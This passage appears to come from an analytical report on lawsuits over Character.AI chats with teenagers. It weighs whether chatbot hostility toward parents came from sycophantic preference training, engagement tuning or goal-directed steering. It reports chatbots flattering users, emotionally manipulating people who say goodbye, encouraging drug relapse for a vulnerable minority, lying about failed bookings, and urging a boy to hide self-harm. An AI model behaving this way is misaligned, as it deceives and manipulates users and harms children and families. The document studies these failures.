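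The developers then train the chatbot toward high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal outcome of this training:

new P(y | x) = old P(y | x) × e^(β · r(x, y)) / Z

The number β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this formula. Shapira and colleagues use it to prove that weak training makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones, and less often if they score lower. Under strong training, a few replies with very high scores can outweigh the average.

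### Two replies to a complaint about a phone

Suppose a teenager writes "my parents limit my phone", and the chatbot has two possible replies:

- A: "That's so unfair. They treat you like a little kid."
- B: "That sounds frustrating. Did they say why?"

The numbers in this example are invented. Before preference training, the chatbot gives reply A 30% of the time. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, so under the Bradley–Terry formula A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5 for each unit of β. The last column shows the result if only 40% of raters preferred A.

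| Strength of training (β) | Share of reply A if 60% of raters prefer it | Share of reply A if 40% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 3 | 59% | 11% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

Four in ten raters preferred the question, but after strong training the chatbot almost never asks it. The result also depends on A's share before training. If a character's definition and the conversation so far had already raised that share to 60%, training at β = 5 would raise it to 92%, so role-play completion and preference training can reinforce each other.

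The same arithmetic makes extreme replies rarer. Suppose reply C is "Your parents are horrible people", and only one rater in ten prefers it to B. At β = 5, training divides the odds of C over B by about 59,000. Raters who like some sympathy but dislike cruelty would therefore produce a chatbot that takes the teenager's side but rarely insults his mother. Preference training can explain the harshest lines in J.F.'s chats only if the raters liked such lines or the reward model scored them much too high.

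### Whether raters prefer agreement

In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found early evidence that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues looked for the same tendency in reward models. They added a hint of a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models.

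The reward models scored agreement higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, so they favored correction more often than not. When the researchers generated several new replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as their theory predicts. But these were factual questions with known answers, and a rater who has read only a teenager's side of an argument has much less basis for correcting him.

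*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) casts more doubt on the idea that people simply prefer validating replies. The Meta researchers used an AI grader to measure how strongly replies validated the user in three large datasets of human choices. The preferred reply was usually just as validating as the rejected one. When they differed, the preferred reply was more often the more validating one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that preference was also reasonable, because the user was right.

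The margins were far less even for claims about morals and relationships, the category that covers complaints about parents:

| Source of the choices | Margin when the user's claim was invalid | Margin when it was contested |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | +23.4 points | +19.6 points |
| HH-RLHF (paid workers acting as users) | +3.4 points | +14.7 points |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries, chosen for diverse values) | −2.3 points | +3.3 points |

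So who rates the replies matters a great deal. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on replies to their own messages, which may be why they favored validation so much. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes a chatbot more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since a rater who shares the mistake will like the reply that repeats it. If a company trained on the votes of teenagers who had just complained about their parents, its chatbot could become much more hostile to parents than if it had hired strangers to rate the replies. The three datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

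Companies can also use a language model as the rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played down those values. The effect is modest, especially since the researchers had picked values likely to produce it.

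### Experiments on personal conflict

The most relevant evidence about finished chatbots comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 11,587 prompts, and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On general requests for advice, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time. The models' rate was "48% higher", which appears to mean 48 percentage points higher, for a rate of about 87%.

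The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where the voters had blamed the writer. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero by design, so any disagreement with the voters counted as extra affirmation. But the voters had read the same one-sided accounts as the models and still blamed the writer, so hearing only J.F.'s side doesn't explain why no character in the quoted replies asked what his parents might have been thinking.

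Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. A preprint from October 2025 included two of the three experiments, with 1,604 participants.

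| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, compared with the critical reply | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were weaker for real conflicts, where people had their own memories to rely on and willingness to repair the relationship fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after sycophancy. Neither a machine-like tone nor a label saying that an AI had written the reply significantly changed these judgments, which suggests that reminding teenagers they are talking to software may not be enough.

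One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A character that calls a rule unfair without asking why the parents made it also leaves out the parents' point of view.

The experiments had no neutral comparison, so they measure the gap between endorsement and criticism, and some of that gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. The researchers found that participants often read "neutral" replies as implicit support. The participants' average age was 38, the conflicts in the live chats were fairly minor, and the researchers didn't check whether people later made up with anyone. J.F., by contrast, was 15 when he began using the app, lived with the people he was complaining about, and talked to characters for months. The experiments make it more believable that agreement hardened his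 view of his parents, but they don't show by how much.

Sycophancy may combine with a tendency to resolve ambiguity. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave GPT, Claude and Gemini ambiguous accounts of other people's behavior. Only nine of 72 replies left the ambiguity open, and the rest settled on a more definite account of what was happening or what to do. A forgotten pencil sharpener could mean that a mother had a busy week or that she doesn't care. If the user is already upset with her, a chatbot that picks one explanation and leans toward the user's mood will tend to pick the second.

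### Long conversations and younger users

Researchers used to test sycophancy mainly with single questions or a few scripted objections, but tests from 2026 use longer exchanges. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, models gave sycophantic answers in 6.99% of multi-turn replies and 2.53% of single-turn ones. Multi-turn rates ranged from 0.41% to over 14% across models, so long chats do not inevitably lead to sycophancy.

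*SPINE* (2026) extends the pressure to 25 turns, with each challenge written in response to the model's last answer. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes this as near-continuous cross-examination. It uses more realistic conversations instead and scores unwarranted agreement separately from real empathy. That distinction is useful for complaints about parents, because a chatbot can tell a boy that losing his phone must be miserable without telling him that his parents are cruel.

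This kind of pressure applies only when the model starts out disagreeing. In the advocacy groups' tests, the Gwen Stacy character disagreed at first, then gave in once the tester proposed sneaking a phone into school. J.F. rarely had to argue with his characters, but the agreement could still have escalated if they restated his complaints more strongly and he accepted the stronger versions.

Personal details can make a chatbot more likely to agree when it shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An earlier conversation full of personal details also raised it, even when the details were about someone else, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Character.AI's user personas and months of confiding in a character supply similar details, though the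 researchers did not test that app.

The 2026 research on younger users describes what people want and report more than it measures effects. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that teenagers valued talking without judgment and felt less embarrassed because a chatbot could not form an opinion of them. Parents reported rare but serious harms, including a chatbot telling a child how to hide an eating disorder. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), parents objected to replies that undermined their authority or helped children get around their rules.

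Child-safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) liked replies that were empathetic, asked clarifying questions and directed young people to human support. Reply B in the phone example does some of this, but it could annoy a teenager who only wants to vent, so a system trained on his ratings might stop producing it.

### Characters and assistants

Most of these studies tested ordinary assistants, and a character may be less agreeable. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small models play 275 personas and respond to opinions that ended with questions like "Don't you agree?" In nine of the models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic. But in the same nine, the personas agreed less on average than the model did without a persona. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time as an assistant and 5% in character.

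An agreeable boyfriend character should therefore flatter a user more than a bully character, and the bully may flatter less than a plain assistant would. The study is a weak guide to Character.AI because it scored single replies by keyword matching and used models much smaller than the leading ones. It is still a reason not to apply the 51% from the Reddit posts directly to Astolfo or Bully Xiao.

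### Which of J.F.'s chats it explains

Sycophancy fits best as an explanation for exchanges where J.F. stated a grievance and the character repeated it more strongly, as in the one about overprotective parents. Astolfo turned his annoyance about house rules into a judgment of his mother, calling her "stubborn and unwilling to budge". *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in chats with people who developed delusions. The chatbots rephrased and extended what users said and told them how important they were. They mostly told those users that their ideas were brilliant, but the same kind of response can also intensify a grievance.

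It fits badly in several other places:

- Shonie brought up self-harm, according to the lawyers, before J.F. had mentioned it. There was no opinion of his to agree with.
- Bully Xiao criticized him for thinking that self-harm would get him attention.
- The Billie Eilish character called him a "spoiled kid" and told him not to act like a baby. It shared his low opinion of his parents but attacked him for putting up with them.
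- Another character carried on after he objected to what it was doing. A model that simply followed the user's wishes would have stopped.

A role with its own script, such as a bully or a troubled girlfriend, explains these replies more easily. Bully Xiao also insulted J.F.'s mother when J.F. was frustrated with her. The chatbot could have been agreeing with him, or playing a bully who insults anyone mentioned.

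The reply that discouraged J.F. from showing his parents his injuries is harder to explain as agreement. An agreeable chatbot should have supported his plan to tell them, but the reply may have agreed with weeks of earlier complaints. The framework of Shapira and colleagues allows for this, since a user can establish a belief over many turns. However, a long conversation contains many beliefs, so anyone can fit this explanation, like the one based on genre, to almost any reply after the fact.

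Nina's case can't help much, because her own messages about her mother are missing.

The lawyers call the replies sycophantic, meaning that they followed J.F.'s lead, but also write that such replies were "not a natural result of J.F.'s conversations". Both claims can be true if his complaints set the direction and the design made the replies more extreme. But the company could then argue that the hostility started with him, and the lawyers would have to show how much the design added.

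### What could settle it

A tester could give the same character both sides of an argument, with a son complaining about his mother in one chat and the mother complaining about him in another. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats siding with both opposing users as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgments. If the character calls the mother controlling in the first chat and the son ungrateful in the second, it is agreeing with whoever is typing. If it attacks the mother in both, its hostility has some other cause.

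This would show that a character is sycophantic, but not that preference training made it so, since a model can also learn to agree from the venting threads in its training data. It is still unclear whether Character.AI used preference training in 2023 and, if so, whose preferences it used. The lawyers' reference to "preference alignment" doesn't settle this, and neither does research on other companies' models.

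The company's rating instructions, its comparison data and any reward model from that year would show whether preference training made the chatbot more hostile toward J.F.'s parents. If the reward model survives, an engineer could give it J.F.'s messages with pairs of possible replies, one attacking his parents and one asking about them, and compare the scores. Higher scores for the attacks would show that training pushed the chatbot toward them. If the questions scored higher, that would mean the hostility came from somewhere else and preference training had probably reduced it.

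## How tuning for engagement could reward isolation and secrecy

A company can also tune a chatbot using what people do after reading its replies, such as writing back at once, closing the app, or returning the next day. This engagement tuning uses people's actions in place of their ratings, so it could make a chatbot more hostile to parents even if users disliked the hostile replies, as long as they kept writing.

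### From chat logs to a score

The company first logs conversations. Software then labels each reply 1 if the user did what the company hoped for, such as writing again within ten minutes or opening the app the next day, and 0 otherwise. Engineers train a reward model, here called the scorer, to predict this label from the conversation so far (x) and the reply (y):

R(x, y) ≈ P(user continues or returns | x, y)

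They can use the scores in two ways. In *best-of-N* selection, the chat model writes N candidate replies and software sends the one with the highest score, so the chat model itself stays the same. In fine-tuning, engineers adjust the chat model's parameters θ to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)] − λ · KL(π_θ ‖ π₀)

E[R(x, y)] is the average score of the adjusted model's replies. The KL term, also used in preference training, penalizes moving the adjusted model's reply probabilities, π_θ, away from the original ones, π₀, and λ sets the size of this penalty.

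Neither method mentions parents, loneliness or secrets. A reply scores well if similar replies came before more use of the app. The company benefits from that use, through growth, subscriptions or data, while the model gains nothing when a teenager stays up until 2 a.m. (Whether such training could also give a model a goal is a separate question.)

### A screen-time limit in invented numbers

Suppose a girl writes at 9:50 p.m. that her mother wants her off her phone by ten. The table gives three possible replies, with invented figures for what users do next.

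| Reply | Write again within ten minutes | Return the next day |
|---|---|---|
| "Ten is fair. Good night, talk tomorrow!" | 40% | 70% |
| "What is she worried about?" | 50% | 72% |
| "She treats you like a baby. Why should she decide when we talk?" | 55% | 66% |

If the company labels replies by what the user does in the next ten minutes, the reply that attacks the mother scores highest. Suppose the chat model writes such an attack 10% of the time. With four candidate replies, the software sends an attack whenever at least one candidate is an attack, which happens 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). With 16 candidates, this rises to 81%. If the company labels replies by next-day visits instead, the attack scores lowest, and the software sends one only when all four candidates are attacks, or once in 10,000 times.

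Nobody in this example wants to set the girl against her mother, and neither model needs to represent that aim. The girl may write back because she is angry, or just because the reply ends with a question.

The scorer can also be wrong about why users keep writing. Hostile replies occur mostly in chats with upset teenagers, who may write more whatever the chatbot replies. A scorer trained on logs may rate hostile replies highly for messages that came from the user's mood. The company could then favor hostility that doesn't hold anyone's attention.

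### Chai's experiment with real users

Chai Research, a competitor of Character.AI, published an early test of this method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used best-of-4 selection on a six-billion-parameter chatbot, which they had fine-tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland. A much smaller model, trained on the app's own logs, scored the replies.

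For 30 days, separate groups of new users talked either to the plain chatbot or to one whose replies a scorer had selected. The researchers tried three scorers:

| What the scorer predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

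These are relative changes. If 10% of users would have returned on day 30 anyway, the best scorer raised that to about 13%. The margins of error on the retention figures were about 4.5 percentage points, so all three effects were clear.

This is good evidence that selecting replies by users' behavior keeps more people on an app. It also shows that longer chats and return visits are different targets, since the scorer that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of an older chatbot called Zo, found that users with very long sessions started fewer sessions, although that was only a correlation. Training for return visits might therefore produce a less clingy chatbot than training for long conversations.

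Irvine and colleagues did not analyze which replies their scorers favored, so those replies may have been funnier, more romantic or more hostile. Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to content. For example, a one-second delay shortened chats by 3%. The paper is unfinished, with "X%" in place of a result, and the company had a commercial reason to report success.

Chai Research's own timeline dates the deployment of its best-of-4 system to March 2023, about a month before J.F. downloaded Character.AI, so at least one companion app was selecting replies this way by then. According to VoiceRank's summary of an interview with Chai's team, a model trained to maximize engagement began ending every message with a question. That habit is mostly harmless, but such training can produce habits like it without anyone intending them.

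### Meta's later system

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase the breadth and depth of engagement, measured from users' aggregate behavior. Meta released eight versions to the public and tested each against a baseline for seven days. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

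Meta relied less on user behavior than Chai did, because its researchers found that data too noisy. Its main reward signal came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta used predictions of whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up only to help choose training examples. A company can therefore pursue engagement mainly through preference training, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart from outside the company.

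Much of Meta's gain may also have come from better characters, so increased use is not by itself a sign of manipulation. The characters followed their instructions 84.8% of the time, up from 59.2%, and the researchers say image generation contributed significantly to engagement.

### When only a few users reward harm

Average results can hide harm to a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a safety-tuned, eight-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most rated sound advice higher, but a minority preferred encouragement. Even when only 2% of users preferred encouragement, the trained model encouraged them while giving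 everyone else appropriate advice.

Feedback from the other 98% of users doesn't prevent the model from treating the 2% differently, because the model bases its reply on the conversation. If the two groups write differently, it can give each group the kind of reply that group rates highly. The simulated minority had backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed the explicit description. By the same logic, a chatbot could treat most teenagers well and still attack the parents of a lonely, angry boy.

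This kind of problem is hard to find and fix. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models. Williams and colleagues also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

The evidence comes from experiments that differed from J.F.'s chats. Language models simulated the users, conversations lasted one or two turns, and the reward was based on a rating rather than on whether the user returned. Training over conversations of up to ten turns became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

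### Replies to users who say goodbye

When a user says goodbye, their wish to leave conflicts with the company's interest in keeping the chat going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. In each of 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and two of them classified the app's reply.

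On Character.AI, 53 of the 200 replies (26.5%) were emotionally manipulative by the study's definition, which includes guilt, pressure to answer and hints that the user will miss something. The average across five of the apps was 37.4%, and the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, had none. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5%, even though its engagement tuning is well documented. Its system may have changed since 2023, but the result is evidence against a simple link between engagement tuning and manipulative replies.

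De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The table shows the effects of three of the possible replies. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 adults imagined receiving a reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds in the chat | Intention to quit (0–100) |
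|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| A hint of "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters of them, participants repeated that they were leaving.

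The needy reply therefore gained a few messages but might lose the user altogether, while the hint kept people in the conversation much longer with no measurable backlash. Training on conversation length would favor both replies over a neutral goodbye, but training on long-term retention would probably favor only the hint, if people act on their stated intentions. The participants were adults with average ages in the forties, but a lonely 13-year-old might find "I need you" flattering.

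None of these replies concerned parents. A parent's time limit also ends a chat, so a user who types "my mom is taking my phone" might get similar replies, but the study didn't test this. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether the manipulative replies came from optimization, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. In some cases, the chatbot could have been continuing a role-play. One reply, in which the character grabs the user's arm, would fit in romantic fiction.

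### Why secrecy is harder to reward

Urging a teenager to keep a secret doesn't usually make him write back sooner. It would benefit the company weeks later, if his parents never found the chats and never deleted the app. A model that scores chatbot replies by predicting the user's activity over the next ten minutes can't learn about that later benefit.

A company could instead compare whole chatbots by 30-day retention, as Chai did, but the effect of encouraging secrecy might be too small to notice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that secrecy comes up with 1% of users, and that encouraging it raises their retention from 30% to 40%. Overall retention would rise only from 30% to 30.1%. Chai's test, with its margin of about 4.5 percentage points, would not have detected a difference that small.

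Secrecy could still spread as a side effect. If romantic scenes keep users chatting, a scorer that rewards engagement will favor them, including scenes of forbidden romance in which the characters keep secrets. Isolation is somewhat easier to reward directly, because a user with fewer plans has more time for the app. But lonely people may use such apps more to begin with, so isolating replies could look more effective in the logs than they are.

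### Character.AI's training loop

Character.AI had the data to tune for engagement. It stored the chats, and its app let users discard a reply and ask for another, the signal that improved Chai's retention most when used alone. The *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* alleges, citing the news site Axios, that the company had a "closed-loop strategy" in which it trained its own model, used it for its chatbots and fed data from their use back into training. According to the complaint, the company switched to adapting open models such as Meta's Llama after a deal with Google in August 2024.

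A company can run a closed loop without tuning for engagement. Engineers can train a model on old chats to teach it natural dialogue, or use them to find and remove bad replies, without labeling anything by whether the user came back. The complaint also alleges that the founders and Google designed the app to put engagement ahead of safety, but that passage cites no document to support this. Several of its examples, such as the three dots that make a chatbot appear to be typing, concern the interface rather than the training of replies.

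Descriptions of the company's engineering come a little closer:

- ZenML, a software vendor that summarized one of the company's talks, reports that engineers adopted a design called multi-query attention after determining that it did not hurt engagement significantly. This is selection by engagement in a weak sense, because they were checking a technical change for damage, not choosing replies.
- AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes Kaiju, the company's family of in-house models, as "designed for engaging conversation". "Engaging" may mean only that people enjoy the conversation.
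- MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, carries a summary of the Kaiju work that mentions "reinforcement learning based on user feedback" as part of safety and alignment. If this is accurate, the company did train replies on users' reactions. But the feedback could have been ratings, reports of bad replies or return visits, and the summary doesn't specify which.

Taken at face value, the MEXC summary is the strongest evidence of the three, but it is also the least reliable source. It is unclear which model J.F. and Juliana were using. No internal document stating what the company trained its models to maximize appears to be public, even with Kentucky's unredacted complaint.

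### The company's finances and incentives

The Texas families' lawyers allege that Character.AI had about 139,000 paying subscribers and operating costs of $30 million a month. At $9.99 each, those subscribers would bring in about $1.4 million a month, less than 5% of the costs. Over a year this comes to $16.7 million, which matches the annual revenue the lawyers cite elsewhere, so the two figures are probably not independent. To break even, the company would have needed about three million subscribers or a monthly fee of around $215.

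The complaint adds that the app did not seem designed to make money from advertising. In the short run, a teenager who chatted all night without paying only increased the company's losses. The company's incentives to keep him were indirect. He might subscribe later, his visits made the company look successful to investors, and his chats were training data, which the lawyers believe was the most valuable part of the business. Google's 2024 deal was worth $2.7 billion, roughly 160 times the annual subscription revenue. That fits the lawyers' view that the company's value did not come mainly from subscriptions, although Google was also hiring the founders and other staff.

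The venture capital firm a16z, which led Character.AI's 2023 funding round, praised the company's model for a "conversational empathy that captures and holds the consumer's attention". It predicted that the biggest winners in AI would include companies with a "magical data feedback loop" between users' engagement and the model.

This is strong evidence that the company's backers wanted engagement to improve the model, but it doesn't show whether or how engineers did this. Co-founder Noam Shazeer described the aim differently in an August 2023 interview quoted in the complaint. He said they had picked a product where "the quality of the AI" mattered most, so that work on either one would also advance the other. Both statements promote the company, and neither describes a training label.

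### Hero's and J.F.'s chats

Engagement tuning would be expected to produce repeated invitations to come back, like Hero's. Hero's advice that Juliana see a therapist could occur with or without such tuning, since an appointment takes only an hour a week and people may well return more often to a chatbot that gives them good advice. Her parents allege that chatbots messaged her whenever she stopped responding. If true, this is more direct evidence of an effort to bring users back, but a company can build such reminders into an app however its model was trained.

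J.F.'s chats fit this explanation less clearly. A scorer that rewards messages for getting a reply should favor questions and unfinished stories, and in the screen-time message the chatbot does ask how he spends the hours without his phone. But that message ends with a judgment of his parents that gives him little to reply to, as do other quoted lines, such as Bully Xiao's insult to his mother. The lawyers may have left out a question that followed, or an angry boy might keep writing without being asked anything.

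### Whether hostility to parents keeps users

No published experiment appears to have measured whether a chatbot's hostility toward parents makes teenagers more likely to return to it. In the farewell experiments, the anger that kept people writing was directed at the chatbot, so it is a poor guide to how a boy would respond to a character that shares his anger at his mother. He might feel understood and return every night, or he might get tired of talking about her.

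Hostility can also make a company lose users. A chatbot's negative remark about J.F.'s parents led A.F. to read his chats and take the app away, so a milder chatbot might have kept him longer. One family's experience can't establish the average effect, but it shows why hostility that gets more messages in one evening could still reduce retention over a month.

The company could have estimated the effect from its old logs without showing anyone another hostile reply. By chance, similar complaints will sometimes have received a hostile reply and sometimes a mild one. Let h be 1 if a reply was hostile and 0 if not, and let z be 1 if the user returned the next day. Engineers can rerun the old model many times on the same conversation to estimate p, the chance that it would have produced a hostile reply there. The effect of hostility on return visits is then approximately the average, over many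 conversations, of

h · z / p − (1 − h) · z / (1 − p)

Dividing by these chances corrects for hostile replies being more common in some conversations than in others. The correction works only where both kinds of reply were reasonably likely. A clearly positive result would mean that training on return visits could have favored attacks on parents. A result near zero would not fully rule that out, because a scorer's output can reflect a teenager's bad mood rather than the effect of the reply. If the company had such a scorer, engineers would also have to run it on J.F.'s messages and see which replies it scored higher.

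## Whether the chatbots were steering users toward a goal of their own

Even if a scorer at Character.AI favored attacks on parents, the model may not have written them to prolong a chat. Goal-directed influence is a stronger claim, because it requires that the model chose its output to move the user toward a result the model itself was pursuing.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether an agent acted because of an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would lose its reason for acting once some other action was certain to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were certain to burn anyway,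 so he did not intend to destroy the car.

An observer can apply this test without knowing the goal, by making an outcome certain and checking whether the behavior changes. Ward and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. By their test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

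In J.F.'s case, the test would be to guarantee his access to the chatbot. If a character called his parents controlling to keep him in the chat, it should do so less once his access is guaranteed. If it was continuing a scene or agreeing with him, the guarantee should make little difference as long as he stays angry.

Goals can also come from instructions. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It kept hinting when the user suggested an apple and stopped when the user suggested a banana. The creator of a Character.AI character could likewise write that the character wants the user all to itself. The model might then pursue that goal throughout the chat, but the goal would be the creator's. The question here is whether the model had a goal that nobody had written into J.F.'s characters.

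### Three meanings of "benefit"

Asking who benefited when a teenager turned away from his parents is not enough to show that the chatbot had a goal. The benefit could be revenue for the company, a longer chat, or an outcome the model was pursuing, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The company could benefit through subscriptions, growth or data. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to attribute an intention to a chatbot, including by its designers' intentions or by effects they could have foreseen. This approach suits regulators, who need someone to hold responsible. The families' lawyers take a similar view in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025* (2025), which accuses the company and its developers of designing chatbots to manipulate children. That accusation concerns what people intended.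 A language model could make money for its owner without having a goal of its own, as a slot machine does for a casino.

Training can reward a chatbot for keeping a chat going. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) define a system as having an incentive for a behavior if the behavior increases its reward during training. The system may still never learn the behavior if it has too little data or training. A model can also manipulate people without such an incentive, by imitating manipulative characters in novels.

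To pursue an outcome, a model must have what Carroll and colleagues call intent. They say a system has intent if we can understand it as engaging in "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". They add that researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, and that finding it in a system would not absolve the designers.

Only this last meaning amounts to goal-directed influence, but some definitions of manipulation are broader. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from them. That would include a chatbot that serves its company's hidden objective, so J.F.'s characters could have been manipulative by this definition even if the model had no goal of its own.

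### What a character could gain in 2023

When A.F. took her son's phone, the model went on answering other users. It generated the replies for every character on the site and ran only when the app's software called it, so it would have received no signal that he was gone.

A chatbot could steer users toward a result without gaining from it, as a chess program does when it plays toward checkmate. But a plan to separate a boy from his parents would take weeks or months, and the model would need some way to keep the plan going for that long.

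Within one chat, the model could reread whatever was still in the context window. For a plan to last across replies, it would have to appear in that text, or the model would have to work it out again each time. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language models settled on later words before writing the earlier ones. This is a form of planning, but it is far easier than planning how to estrange a boy from his family.

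It is unclear what a character could remember between chats in 2023, because no technical account from then appears to be public. The Texas complaint quotes marketing that promised AIs able to "hear you, understand you, and remember you". In her written Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) alleged a "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Neither explains how the memory worked or whether different characters shared it.

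If the characters did not share a memory, Astolfo could not have drawn on what Bully Xiao had written unless J.F. mentioned it. Any common effort would have to come from a tendency in their shared model that appeared separately in each chat. Such a tendency is possible and requires no memory. It would be harder for the characters to carry out a plan in stages, with one winning J.F.'s trust and another using it against his parents.

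### Six signs of steering

Behavior alone is an uncertain guide to goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. On one formal definition, the mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese if that goal predicts its movements well, but this doesn't settle what counts as wanting cheese. A sign of steering is therefore useful only if the other explanations predict something different. Six signs meet that standard to varying degrees:

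- The model raises the topic unprompted. Role-play completion and sycophancy both need something to continue or agree with. A model that was trying to turn a user against his parents could bring them up in a chat about dragons.
- The push persists across unrelated characters. A possessive boyfriend may attack a user's parents because possessive boyfriends do that in stories, but a math tutor has no such reason. This sign separates steering from role-play better than it separates steering from sycophancy, since one agreeable model can voice both characters.
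- The model changes tactics when the user resists. An agreeable chatbot gives in. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system adapts in a way that maintains or increases its influence on a person, its behavior looks planned. An example would be a character that moves from insults to guilt to flattery, all to stop a boy from talking to his mother.
- The model targets whoever threatens access. Suppose a boy is furious with his sister, but his father controls the phone. A character that agrees with him will criticize the sister, while one that is protecting access has more reason to criticize the father.
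- The model hides its aim from parents or moderators. Forbidden romances are full of secrets too, so the clearest sign would be a character that behaves differently when an adult seems to be reading. Openness doesn't prove innocence, however. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses guilt trips to show that covertness is an imperfect test of manipulation.
- The model forgoes a reply that fits now for a later result. A character might tell an angry boy to obey his parents for a week so that they don't delete the app. Completion, agreement and training on the next ten minutes all favor a reply that works immediately.

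The published material on the three teenagers allows few firm answers:

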